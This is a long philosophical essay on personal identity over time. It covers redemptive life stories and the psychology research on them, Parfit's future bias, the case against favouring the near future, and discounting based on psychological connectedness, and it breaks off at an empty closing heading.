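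In the experiments, people wrote short answers about what had set them on their path, what they were striving for, who helped, what stood in their way, how they grew and what legacy they had left. They then described how they might see themselves as heroes on an epic journey. A control group wrote about topics such as two noticeable items in their homes. In a study of 381 people, those who wrote about the journey then rated the meaning in their lives at 5.14 on average, compared with 4.83 in the control group. This is a small difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

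Another 449 people took part in a study designed to find out what produces the effect. Some wrote about the parts of the journey in random order, without any mention of heroes. Others described eight separate episodes of themselves as an "epic hero". The average ratings of meaning were:

| | Wrote about the parts of the journey | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Described themselves as heroes | 5.73 | 5.49 |
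| Did not | 5.20 + 0.26 = 5.46 | 5.20 |

People who described themselves as heroes averaged 0.29 higher than the control group, and people who wrote about the parts in random order averaged 0.26 higher. If the two effects add up, people who did both should average 5.75, and they averaged 5.73. Rogers and colleagues conclude that both the parts and the heroic framework matter. But if tying the parts together into one story had its own benefit, we would expect the full exercise to do better than the sum of the two effects, and it didn't. It also didn't do reliably better than either half alone. People may have felt better because they thought about their friends, their goals and their finer moments, which Strawson could do too.

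The researchers asked about meaning immediately after the exercise, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Participants who had just spent ten minutes on their growth and their legacy may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. In a further study, 267 people wrote about their most important personal problem and returned the next day for one of the two exercises. Those who wrote about the journey said they were coping better, but independent coders rated the two groups' plans for dealing with their problems about the same.

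*A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* (Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw, 2025) measured the well-being of 132 students before and after they wrote about a turning point in their lives. American students who told more redemptive stories felt better afterwards. The 25 students in Britain showed a similar pattern, but they were too few to rule out chance. The students also chose their own stories. A student who has got over a bad breakup can easily write a redemptive story about it and enjoy doing so, while one who hasn't may feel worse after writing about it.

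Mansfield and colleagues also mention earlier work in which newly recovering alcoholics who described their last drink as the start of a change for the better were more likely to be sober several months later. This is better evidence that the story has an effect, since people told it before the outcome was known. But those with good prospects of staying sober may have sensed this and told a more hopeful story as a result.

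### Stories that aren't true

Strawson thinks that telling one's life as a story usually does more harm than good, because people smooth and embellish the facts with each retelling and so move away from the truth about themselves. He takes research on how the brain stores memories to show that every conscious recall alters them a little.

He also concedes that a story doesn't have to be false. A good historian selects and connects events without inventing any, and a person can do the same with her own life. People also don't always revise in their own favor. John Dean testified about his conversations with President Nixon during the Watergate scandal, and tapes later showed that he got many of the words wrong but was right about each person's position. Schechtman can therefore require accuracy without giving up life stories. And if recalling the past alters the memory of it, this also happens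 to a person who doesn't make the past into a story.

One of the hero's-journey experiments somewhat supports Strawson's worry. Participants studied strings of letters that followed a hidden rule, then tried to pick out which of 30 new strings also followed it. Those who had just written about their heroic journey saw the pattern in more strings, 12.3 on average compared with 11.1 in the control group, but they were no better at telling the right strings from the wrong ones. Rogers and colleagues reply that events in real life seldom have a true meaning to get right.

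That may be so for some events, but many redemptive stories include claims about causes. One American student in the study by Mansfield and colleagues learned at 16 that she had type 1 diabetes. Almost four years later she wrote that the illness had made her more patient, understanding and independent, and that she was grateful for it. She may be right. But many people become more patient and independent between 16 and 20 without getting diabetes, and she can't find out how she would have turned out without it. If she would have learned the same things anyway, the illness isn't redeemed in Velleman's sense, however much the story comforts her. A hedonist will count the comfort as good for her either way. Someone who thinks that understanding one's own life is good in itself will say that, if the story is false, believing it is also bad for her in one way.

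### Lives that don't fit the approved plot

Psychologists use the term "master narratives" for the plots that a culture offers its members. In *Personal, Master, and Alternative Narratives*, McLean and Syed (2015) propose studying how people's own stories develop in relation to these plots. Redemption is one such plot in the United States. Mansfield and colleagues describe research showing that American listeners prefer redemptive stories and the people who tell them. Some of the benefit of telling a redemptive story may therefore come from other people's approval, and someone whose life went differently can't get that approval honestly.

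One of the students wrote about a best friend who died at 17, when the friend's boyfriend hit her with his car. The student had pushed everyone else away since then and drew no lesson from what happened. A listener who pressed for some sign of growth would be asking the student to either lie or feel that the grief was a failure. Strawson makes the same complaint about philosophers who say everyone needs a life story, because they can needlessly distress people who don't have one.

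Defenders of life stories can reply that redemption isn't the only plot a life story can have. When researchers asked people in Britain to imagine living through a national tragedy, many described carrying on with lasting scars, without claiming to have become better people. Rogers and colleagues, whose participants were all American, suggest that tragic stories might suit people in some cultures better than heroic journeys. Even in the United States, people tell fewer than half of their important memories as stories of redemption.

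This reply works better for people who need a different story than for people whose main problem is their circumstances. Rogers and colleagues suggest that American communities with many deaths from suicide and drugs need new stories about themselves as well as social and economic programs. But people in a town that has lost its only factory may already have an accurate story, and they could reasonably want jobs before a new one.

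It also doesn't help people who want no story at all. Strawson thinks therapy can work for them too. A patient may learn that something in her childhood made her anxious, much as she might learn that she got a scar by falling out of a pram. She can use that knowledge without making it part of a life story, or even feeling that she was that child.

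## A painful operation that is over and one still to come

Even people who feel closely tied to their past selves seem to mind past pain much less than future pain. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in a hospital. Surgeons there operate without anesthetic because the patient has to cooperate, and afterwards they give a drug that erases the last few hours from memory. His nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them he is. Either he had ten hours of pain yesterday in the longest operation on record, or he will have one hour of pain later today in a short one. While she checks, he hopes he had the long operation yesterday.

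The patient is hoping for a life with nine more hours of pain. On the additive view that life is worse, since the two lives are otherwise alike. A holist would probably agree, because nine extra hours of forgotten pain don't make a life a better story.

Parfit adds the amnesia to make the comparison fair, since memories of pain can themselves hurt and nobody has memories of a pain still to come. With the drug, the patient has in either case only a belief about the pain and some idea of how awful it is. The preference doesn't depend on forgetting, though. In a second version, he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long, and he still hopes that he had five hours of pain and it is over, rather than two hours with one more to come.

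Philosophers call this future bias, the tendency to care more about one's future pains and pleasures than about equal past ones. It leads people to prefer that pains be over but that pleasures be still to come, so on the last evening of a vacation they wish it were still ahead of them.

### A man without the bias

Many philosophers think it irrational to favor the near future, because a pain hurts just as much whenever it comes. The same reasoning applies to past pain, so it implies that the patient is irrational to feel relieved when he learns that his ten hours are over, which few people can believe. If his relief is reasonable, timing can affect how much a pain matters, and we need some other objection to favoring the near future.

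Parfit describes a man he calls Timeless to show that a person could lack the bias. Timeless is also waiting for news of an operation, but his lasts ten hours whether it is past or still to come. The nurse returns with the good news that he had it yesterday, and he stays just as glum. He says his ordeal was just as long and painful, and is just as much a part of his life. Most of us think he is making a mistake, but it's hard to say what the mistake is, because telling him that the pain is over only repeats that it is in the past.

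His attitude also has advantages. He gets no relief when bad things end, but he isn't sad when good things end either. He can dwell on his best memories and ignore the bad ones, though being that selective would be dangerous when planning ahead. On the last day of his life, he could enjoy looking back on all of it as much as he once enjoyed looking forward. Parfit admits that this wouldn't console people whose pleasure in the future comes from making plans. He still concludes that future bias is bad for us on the whole, but he doesn't think this makes it irrational, since grief also makes people unhappy without being a mistake.

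### Relief and the passage of time

The philosopher Arthur Prior argued in 1959 that we can learn something about time itself from relief. A man who says "thank goodness that's over" after a visit to the dentist is thankful that the visit is past. Prior took this to be a further fact, which no list of dates contains. The man may have known on Thursday that the visit would end at noon on Friday, but that was no comfort then. If Prior is right, time really passes, and future bias may be a response to something real. *Future bias in action* (2020) credits Prior and Parfit with prompting much of the recent debate.

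Relief is rather weak evidence for this. Some philosophers treat "now" like "here", as a word that only indicates the speaker's position. On their view, the man learns on Friday afternoon where he stands in relation to the pain, much as a hiker learns from a map that the steep part is behind her. Parfit said in a 1995 interview that he was inclined to think that time's passage is a myth, and that this supports caring equally about past and future experiences.

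Parfit also thought that appealing to the passage of time would justify too much. Suppose an exile hears that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain. The next day he learns that the news was late, and that she has already been through those months and died. If past pain doesn't matter, he should be greatly relieved. But Parfit thought the exile would be nearly as distressed as before. The exile would feel much the same if his mother had enjoyed a month free of pain before she died, so her painful death isn't the only thing that upsets him.

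Parfit considers the reply that we feel sympathy for other people's past suffering but concern only for what is still to come. He answers that learning the true dates would hardly change the son's distress, though it should change if his concern had ended and only sympathy remained. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* points out a flaw in the example. If the mother's suffering is already over, she had a shorter life, which gives her son another reason to wish the suffering were still to come.

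### What nobody can change

The obvious defense of future bias is that worrying about the past is useless because nobody can change it. Parfit replies with the example of a prisoner who knows that his guards will torture him this afternoon. The prisoner can't prevent the torture, but he still dreads it and is relieved when it is over.

A defender of the bias toward the future can say that feelings follow general rules. We can often affect the future but never the past, so a creature that dreads only future pains will do better than one that broods equally over old ones. This probably explains where the bias came from. But nearer dangers are also more urgent, so we can explain a preference for the near future in the same way. Most philosophers who offer this defense think that preference is irrational.

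Latham, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in *Future bias in action*, using scenarios about electric shocks. People were less future-biased when they believed they could affect the past, but they were still substantially biased. So our inability to change the past seems to explain only part of the bias. The participants also thought their preferences were correct, which makes the bias look less like a mistake they would fix on reflection.

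Dorsey (2017) observes in *Future-Bias* that the preference is so common that many philosophers have taken its rationality for granted. He gives it a qualified defense and rejects the charge that it leads people to act irrationally. Antti Kauppinen holds that the preference is permissible only if the person never acts on it. Nobody can act on it by moving an operation into the past, but people do let it shape their plans. Parfit remembered deciding at his tenth birthday party that he would always eat the marzipan last, to keep the best part ahead of him. He loses nothing by this plan if the marzipan tastes as good at the end.

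### Two pills and an extra minute of pain

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a patient whose future bias does leave her worse off. On Monday she enters a hospital that will give her one of two courses of surgery, with an equal chance of each. The early course means four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or 300 minutes in total. The late course means three hours on Thursday, or 180 minutes. She forgets each operation for several days afterward. She also dislikes risk, so she will accept a slightly worse average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes. People do the same when they buy fire insurance from a company that expects to make a profit.

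On Monday the hospital offers her a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it because it halves the difference in pain between the two courses and adds only one minute to the average.

On Wednesday she doesn't know whether she had surgery the day before. She now cares only about the pain still to come, so the early course has become the better outcome. The hospital offers a second pill, which adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and removes 30 minutes if she is on the late one. This narrows the gap between the two outcomes without changing the average, so she takes it too.

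| Minutes of pain | Early course | Late course | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, all pain, no pill | 300 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| Monday, all pain, first pill | 271 | 211 | 60 | 241 |
| Wednesday, pain to come, first pill | 31 | 211 | 180 | 121 |
| Wednesday, pain to come, both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 | 121 |
| All pain, both pills | 301 | 181 | 120 | 241 |

Whichever course she is on, she suffers one minute more than if she had refused both pills, for no benefit. Knowing about both offers from the start doesn't help. If on Monday she expects to take the second pill later, she faces either 330 or 150 minutes of pain, and the first pill still narrows the gap. By Wednesday she has already taken the first pill, so she can no longer refuse both.

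Her future bias affects the second choice. If she also counted Tuesday's pain, she would compare totals of 271 and 211, see that the second pill widens the gap, and refuse it. With these numbers, she will take the second pill even if she gives past pain some weight, as long as it is less than five-eighths of the weight she gives future pain.

Dougherty sees four ways to respond. We can deny that the patient is irrational, or we can blame her future bias, her dislike of risk, or only the combination of the two. He tentatively blames the future bias. People's preferences often change without irrationality, as when a young liberal becomes a conservative in middle age. But the conservative rejects her earlier views, while the patient thinks that each of her preferences, Monday's and Wednesday's, is right for its own day. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* agrees that nobody should combine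 future bias with a strong dislike of risk, and discusses whether that counts against future bias.

This argument counts only a little against future bias. On both days the patient would rather take no pills than two, so she could avoid taking both by resolving on Monday to take neither and keeping that resolution. Dougherty replies that the same defense would excuse someone who prefers chocolate to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate, and who keeps paying to swap one for another. That seems right, but unlike the patient's preferences, this person's conflict even at a single moment.

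In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015), Dougherty argues outright that future bias is irrational. He thinks that reason requires us to settle on a fixed way of weighing pleasures or pains against goods of other kinds. A future-biased person will find it hard to stick to one, since before an hour of pain it may seem a lot to endure for a prize, but once it is over it may seem well worth it.

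### Regret, and whether neutrality covers the past

Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that anyone who rejects a preference for the near future should also give up future bias. One of their arguments is that future-biased people who try to avoid regret can make their own lives worse. Suppose a woman wins a free dinner and can have it on Monday or Saturday. If she goes on Monday, she will spend the rest of the week wishing the dinner were still ahead. If she goes on Saturday, she will never wish she had gone earlier. To avoid regret, she should choose Saturday even if the Monday dinner is worth 10 to her and the Saturday dinner only 6, provided that past pleasures count for nothing to her.

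The argument is weaker if past pleasures count for something. Suppose she gives them a fifth of the weight of future ones. On Tuesday she values a finished Monday dinner at 2 and a coming Saturday dinner at 6, so if she went on Monday, she regrets it. By Sunday both dinners would be in the past, worth 2 and 1.2, so if she went on Saturday, she now regrets that. Each choice brings some regret, and she has to ask which would be worse. She might also wonder why a regret she can foresee, and from which she will learn nothing new about the dinners, should count against the better one.

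Greene and Sullivan also argue that the bias is arbitrary. *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of a friend on the other side of the world who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have about an hour tomorrow. Greene and Sullivan find it easy to hope for the shorter operation. They suggest that emotions such as dread distort our judgment about our own pains, and that we think more clearly about someone far away.

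Brink likewise thinks that whether something is past or future makes no difference in itself. He adds that if people have the bias only about their own pleasures and pains, it looks like a poor candidate for a principle of reason. Scheffler is more willing to trust the preference. Sidgwick had called equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of rationally pursuing pleasure. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler answers that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong, because most people have robust preferences that conflict with equal concern. A common preference can still be irrational, but if Scheffler is right, Sidgwick can't appeal to common sense for support.

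One could limit neutrality to the future by arguing that every decision is about what happens next. This view gives sensible advice to someone choosing when to have an operation, and it doesn't treat a patient's relief that the operation is over as irrational. But it gives up the simplest argument for neutrality, that a pain is equally bad whenever it occurs. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of the debate, Podgorski (2025) finds it surprisingly difficult to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't.

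### What people prefer when researchers ask

The argument from arbitrariness depends on what people prefer, and for years philosophers relied on their own reactions and one set of experiments. In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people to set fair pay for dull work. People wanted $125.04 on average for five hours of future data entry, which iCog's *Is the future more valuable than the past?* gives as 101% more than for the same work already done. In another experiment, people wanted 60% more for their own future work than for their own past work, but set the same pay for a stranger's past and future work. The difference also disappeared when the same person priced both past and future work, which suggests that people thought it unreasonable once they noticed it.

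This evidence is now doubtful. El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry*, closely repeated two of the experiments and did not find the effect on pay. Pay is in any case an indirect measure of how much someone minds an experience, since it also depends on what they consider a fair wage.

*Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, by Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton, asked 813 Americans directly about their preferences. Some imagined an astronaut five years into a ten-year voyage who can't remember whether a meal, either a favorite or a hated one, was yesterday or will be tomorrow. The astronaut was either the participant or a man called Freddie. Others read about events on Earth that the astronaut would never experience, either the award of a community prize or the release of embarrassing photos. Participants answered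 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no future bias and higher numbers meant more.

The average for meals was 5.76 when people imagined themselves and 4.87 when they imagined Freddie, and most people were future-biased in both cases. The averages for the prize and the photos were 4.15 and 4.47. About half of the participants were future-biased about the photos, and fewer than half were future-biased about the prize. So the bias is strongest for one's own pleasures and pains, as philosophers had expected, but it isn't confined to them.

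In these cases a person could use the date merely to break a tie. Greene and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with Parfit's ratio of ten to one, in which the astronaut had either ten meals in the past, the last one yesterday, or one meal tomorrow. They excluded 220 of the 522 participants, mostly for not answering or for failing an attention check, which left 302.

| Share of participants who preferred | For themselves | For Freddie |
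|---|---|---|
| Ten hated meals in the past to one tomorrow | 62.5% | 77.1% |
| One favorite meal tomorrow to ten in the past | 12.9% | 16.2% |

Most people shared Parfit's preference about bad experiences, for Freddie as well as for themselves. Wheeler's dissertation also found that people prefer past pain to future pain, for themselves and for others, and will accept extra past pain to avoid future pain. But most people in the astronaut experiment preferred the larger number of good experiences, even though those were in the past.

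*Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that people do favor future pleasures when the past pleasure is twice as large as the future one, but not when it is ten times as large. If we assume that pleasures add up, a typical person gives a past pleasure between a tenth and a half of the weight of a future one. By the same reasoning, a past hated meal gets less than a tenth of the weight of a future one. These figures are rough because they come from different people answering questions about imaginary meals, and a hated meal is a mild ordeal compared with surgery without anesthetic.

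The results weaken the argument that future bias must be arbitrary, since people drop it when they think about others. Greene and colleagues suggest an argument based instead on the difference between good and bad experiences. If the bias were a reasonable response to the passage of time, it is hard to see why a past pleasure should keep more of its importance than a past pain, since both are over.

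Parfit's exile may still be right about his own feelings. Freddie is alive, and participants could easily imagine being him and feeling glad that the hated meals were over. Parfit similarly predicted that a son would be less distressed about his mother's past pain if she were still alive and no longer minded it. If she is dead, he cannot share her relief.

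## Whether to take a smaller pleasure now or a larger one later

People also care about how far ahead a good or bad thing is. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who cares more about his near future simply because it is nearer. Suppose Proximus can have a weekend by the sea this month, worth 6 units of well-being to him, or wait a year for a longer holiday worth 10. He takes the weekend, even though he knows both figures, is thinking clearly, and is certain that he could go on either trip.

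Parfit adds that Proximus does not regret this tendency. Hume noticed it in himself and said he might very much regret it. Someone who regrets a preference already has a reason of his own to resist it. Proximus has no such reason, so anyone who thinks he is making a mistake has to say what the mistake is.

We can't always tell from people's choices whether they care more about the near future. Parfit describes a patient who can have a painful treatment now or wait a year for equipment that will make it half as painful. The patient also cares half as much about things a year away, so the later treatment bothers him only a quarter as much. But if he waits, he will spend the year dreading it. He may therefore choose the worse pain now and look like someone who doesn't favor the near future.

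### Good reasons to want things sooner

Most people would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year, and Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives three good reasons for this. They could invest the money and end up with more than $100. They may be richer in a year, so an extra $100 will matter less to them. And they may die before they can spend it.

None of these reasons applies to Proximus. He can't invest well-being and earn interest on it. A unit of well-being is worth the same to him however well off he is, and he is certain to get the holiday if he waits. Uncertainty would explain his choosing the weekend only if he thought the holiday had less than a 60% chance of happening. Without such reasons, his preference for the weekend is a pure time preference. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000) similarly distinguishes caring less about a future event because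 it will bring less utility from caring less about the future utility itself.

The distinction is harder to apply to real choices. A student who takes $50 today over $60 next month may do so only because they doubt that the researcher will pay later. Podgorski says it is still controversial how much of people's impatience is pure time preference, and *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* questions whether we can cleanly separate the two kinds. Critics of Proximus don't need to settle this. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* argues that one can object to favoring the near future without assuming that anyone has a pure time preference.

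### A constant discount rate

Economists usually describe impatience with a model that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. If w(t) is a person's well-being t years from now and r is her yearly discount rate, the value she now gives to her future is

V = Σₜ w(t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

If r is zero, this is the sum of her well-being over the rest of her life. If r is 3 percent a year, one unit of well-being thirty years from now counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or about 0.41, and a unit sixty years from now as about 0.17. After 78 years the weight is about a tenth, so she would be roughly indifferent between an hour of pain now and ten hours then.

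Samuelson's model, called exponential discounted utility (EDU), assumed a constant discount rate for simplicity, according to *A New Argument for EDU*. Samuelson's paper was mainly about how to measure utility, as Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. Many economists and philosophers have since come to treat a constant rate as the rational way to discount, if one discounts at all.

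Someone who discounts future pleasures at a constant rate doesn't change her mind merely because time passes. Suppose her rate is 3 percent a year and she has to choose between 9.8 units of pleasure in thirty years and 10 units in thirty-one. She prefers the 9.8, because the extra year's delay makes the 10 worth only about 9.7 to her by comparison. Thirty years later, the 10 still requires an extra year's wait, so she still prefers the 9.8. If her discount rate depended on how far off the delay was, she might reverse her plan.

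But a person can be consistent and still be very imprudent. To prefer 6 units now to 10 in a year, Proximus needs an annual discount rate of more than 67 percent, so each year of delay reduces the value of a pleasure or pain to less than 0.6 of what it was. After ten years, less than about 0.006 of the value is left. If he applies the same rate to everything, he would rather have 165 hours of pain in ten years than one hour today. He will never reverse this preference simply because the date gets closer, so if he is irrational, it must be for some reason other than inconsistency.

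Economists who accept any constant rate of pure time preference require much less of Proximus than Sidgwick did, because Sidgwick accepted only a rate of zero.

### Other people's futures

In 1928, the British mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. He was writing about how much a nation should save, and the people who enjoy those savings are often not the ones who made the sacrifice. Proximus, however, gives up his own later holiday when he takes his weekend now.

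Economists compare one generation's consumption with another's by using a social discount rate, which they usually break down with a formula named after Ramsey:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is how fast consumption per person is growing, η (eta) is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ (delta) is pure time preference. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, the social discount rate is 3% even when δ is zero. A government can therefore discount future consumption substantially without giving anyone's well-being less weight.

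In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen asks whether we may give less weight to later generations because they are less closely related to us. Parents do favor their children over strangers, and their great-great-grandchildren are nearly strangers. That argument doesn't apply to Proximus, who will be just as closely related to himself next year as he is now. People could think they may do as they like with their own futures and still agree with Ramsey about other people's.

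### Pain on Tuesdays

Rawls called equal concern for all parts of one's life "a feature of being rational". This states the principle but gives no reason to accept it. In his best-known argument, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would.

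In a 1995 interview, Parfit compared this man to people who favor the near future. He thought that if postponing an ordeal will make it worse, that is a reason not to postpone it, and that its being further in the future is no reason to postpone it.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man with this Future Tuesday Indifference. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that, if his preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, because the earlier ones plan to make the Tuesday self suffer. So we may be objecting to this conflict rather than to the odd importance he gives to Tuesdays.

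Podgorski removes the conflict by imagining a man called Garfield who especially dislikes having pain on Mondays, whether past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anesthetic on Tuesday than one with anesthetic on Monday. He is also relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. His preferences never change, yet he still seems to be making a mistake. The obvious explanation is that the day of the week gives him no reason to prefer one pain to another, so his preference is arbitrary. A preference for chocolate over vanilla isn't arbitrary, because the person enjoys the taste of chocolate more. But Garfield's pains don't feel worse on Mondays, and Proximus wouldn't enjoy his holiday less because it came next year.

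This argument works only if preferences need reasons, which followers of Hume deny. Hume thought that a preference is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. He said it was not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". A Humean can still criticize preferences that conflict with each other, but Proximus's preferences don't conflict, and he knows all the facts.

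A further problem for desire theorists is that their view seems to give Garfield a reason to prefer that his pains come on Tuesdays. If getting what he wants is good for him, then a pain on Tuesday is better for him in one way, because that is when he wants it. Podgorski points out that the usual restrictions on which desires count don't exclude this one. Garfield's desire is about his own life, and we can suppose that he is fully informed and knows when he gets what he wants. Desire theorists who think he is irrational need some other restriction.

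Parfit thought Garfield's kind of preference was so clearly irrational that we should reject any theory that can't explain why. Żuradzki, in *Time-biases and Rationality*, finds it very hard to say which requirement of rationality people break by favoring the near future. He thinks future bias does break one, though most people would say the reverse.

Proximus seems less strange than a man who ignores Tuesdays. This may be partly because, unlike the day of the week, how far off something is usually helps us judge how certain it is, how vividly we can imagine it and how much we will have changed by then. But Proximus isn't responding to any of those things, and when we remember this, he looks much more like the man who ignores Tuesdays.

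### Who pays and who benefits

A pain won't hurt less because it comes later. Parfit calls this by far the best objection to Proximus, but he thinks someone who believes in putting his own interests first can't use it. Such a person cares less about a stranger's pain, even though it doesn't hurt less because it is a stranger's. Proximus can ask him why it is reasonable to care less about a pain because it is someone else's, but not because it is later.

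Sidgwick thought that if one may ask "Why should I sacrifice my own happiness for the greater happiness of another?", one may also ask why one should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future.

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink answers that people get something back for the sacrifices they make for their own future. If Proximus gives up the weekend for the holiday, he loses 6 units and later gets 10. If he gives up the weekend so that a stranger can have the holiday, he loses 6 and gets nothing unless the stranger gives him something in return. Robert Nozick made a similar point against utilitarians, who are willing to make one person worse off to benefit others more. He objected that this person has only one life and doesn't get the benefit.

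One might object that Proximus this month doesn't get the holiday either, because it goes to Proximus next year. Brink replies that a self that exists only for a moment can't be compensated, since it doesn't last long enough to act and then receive a benefit. We could talk about longer stretches of a person's life instead, but any given day belongs to countless overlapping stretches, so it would be unclear who made the sacrifice and who had to be compensated. Brink compares these stretches to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out, although the rope is the more natural thing to talk about. Many things people want, such as success in a long project, are also available only to someone who lasts for a good while.

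This is a good reply to anyone who says that next year's Proximus is a stranger to him, but it doesn't show that Proximus has to wait. If he takes the weekend, he still gets something in return for giving up the holiday, though only 6 units instead of 10. The real objection to his choice is that 6 is less than 10, which he admits.

### What a person wants now

Perhaps a rational person doesn't have to put his own long-term good first. On Parfit's present-aim theory, what someone has most reason to do depends on what he wants when he acts. On the simplest version, no desire is irrational, and each person should do whatever best fulfills his present desires. Proximus should then take the weekend if that is what he most wants, all things considered.

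The present-aim theory differs from the view that only present experiences matter. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for good if he endures it for one more minute. He could press a button to stop it at once, but the agony would return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about his present state of mind would press the button, which Parfit finds absurd. On the present-aim theory, a normal person shouldn't press it, because one of the things he wants now is to avoid fifty years of agony.

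Parfit prefers a "critical" version of the theory, which allows that some desires are irrational and others are rationally required. He supports it with the case of someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people. This person cares more about their survival than his own. He isn't trying to avoid guilt, and he would have had a good life if he had let them die. Parfit argues that the desire to save them is no less rational than self-interest, and says the same of an artist's desire to create a masterpiece.

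These examples don't help Proximus much, because the hero and the artist give up some of their own well-being for something else they value, while he gives up a larger pleasure for a smaller one. Parfit points out that one can accept the critical version and still hold that people must care equally about all parts of their lives, though they may care more about other things. On this view, Proximus would be irrational to give up his holiday for the weekend, even though a painter could be rational to ruin her health for a great painting.

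### Caring less about a more distant self

Parfit also argued that a person "can rationally care less" about his further future because he will have less in common with himself then. People have direct psychological connections with themselves at other times, for example when they remember an experience, carry out an intention or keep a belief. The number of these connections usually falls over time. In Ahmed's example, half of a woman's current mental states directly connect her with herself in one year, but only a tenth connect her with herself in five years. If her concern is proportional to these connections, a unit of well-being in five years is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a unit in one year.

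This discounting depends on how much the person changes, not on how much time passes, so it isn't a pure time preference. Someone with Alzheimer's disease could reasonably discount the future more steeply than other people. Podgorski adds that a man who expects a week of severe hormonal disruption might have more in common with himself next month than with himself tomorrow. He should then care more about next month than about tomorrow. The argument would justify Proximus's choice only if he were going to lose more than 40% of his connections within a year.

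Brink objects that people would have less reason to improve themselves if they gave less weight to future years in which they will have changed more. Suppose an addict would have a well-being of 4 a year if he carried on and 6 if he recovered. Because recovery would change him more, he gives those years a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the years as an addict. The discounted values are 3.2 for carrying on and 3.0 for recovering, so on this view he should stay addicted, which seems clearly wrong.

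Brink also says that people stay connected with their future selves through great changes if they play a suitable part in causing them. Parfit could use this to answer the objection, because an addict who works hard to recover would then keep most of his connections and so have good reason to recover. But if connections survive such large changes, they will also survive most of the changes in ordinary life, and Parfit can justify only a little discounting.

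Brink also replies that being the same person over time depends on psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of eighty may have few direct connections with herself at twenty, but she has many with herself at seventy-nine, who had many with herself at seventy-eight, and so on back to twenty. Brink thinks that if continuity is what matters, she had no reason at twenty to care less about being eighty. This answers Parfit only if continuity is all that matters. Parfit thinks people also have reason to care about their future because of connectedness, the direct connections themselves, which could fade while continuity remains complete.

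Brink's best reply is that all the years of a person's life are equally parts of that life, however closely they are connected with today. Parfit had considered this and compared it to a family. His cousin is just as much a relative as his children are, but the cousin doesn't have an equal claim to his estate. Brink answers that the comparison would be fair only if the estate belonged to the whole family, and then equal shares would seem right. He thinks a life likewise belongs to the whole person, not to the person as he is today. This reply depends on accepting that the whole person is the one who decides, which is roughly what Parfit was questioning.

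Reactions to particular cases may help more. Jeff McMahan describes a woman of twenty with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years, but it would erase all her memories and completely change her character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that she should take it, and his explanation is that she is only weakly connected to the person she would become. If the years are equally good, then to refuse she would have to give each year after the treatment less than a twelfth of the weight she gives a year without it.

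Podgorski expects that most people would take the treatment. He also offers his own case, in which a man called Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will take away his memories and alter his personality for a day. Jekyll can have an hour of pain before he takes the pill or two hours while it is working. If pain during that day had a twelfth of its normal weight, the two hours would count as only ten minutes, and Jekyll should choose them. Podgorski thinks it is fairly clear that he should choose the single hour. This seems right, and it suggests that people who would refuse McMahan's treatment are thinking of the friends and plans they would lose, not that pain matters less when it happens to someone with a different personality.

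Ahmed objects instead that this kind of discounting won't have a constant rate. Some connections, such as memories of ordinary events, fade much faster than others, such as character traits. He compares this to a lump of two radioactive substances, one of which decays quickly. The lump loses atoms fast at first, then more slowly once most of what remains is the slower-decaying one. Suppose a woman loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day, and gives the two equal weight. A day's delay multiplies the value of a pleasure by 0.68 if the delay starts tomorrow and by 0.72 if it starts the day after. If she keeps discounting this way, she can reverse her own plans at a loss.

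Parfit had another way to criticize people who neglect their future. He imagines a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. If the boy has so little connection with the old man he will become that his indifference isn't irrational, Parfit suggests we should treat it like indifference to somebody else. It would be morally wrong for the boy to risk causing another person such suffering, so great imprudence may be morally wrong too. This gives the old man a complaint against the boy, and it means that people who save for their old age are being partly generous as well as prudent.

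### Making the future self feel closer

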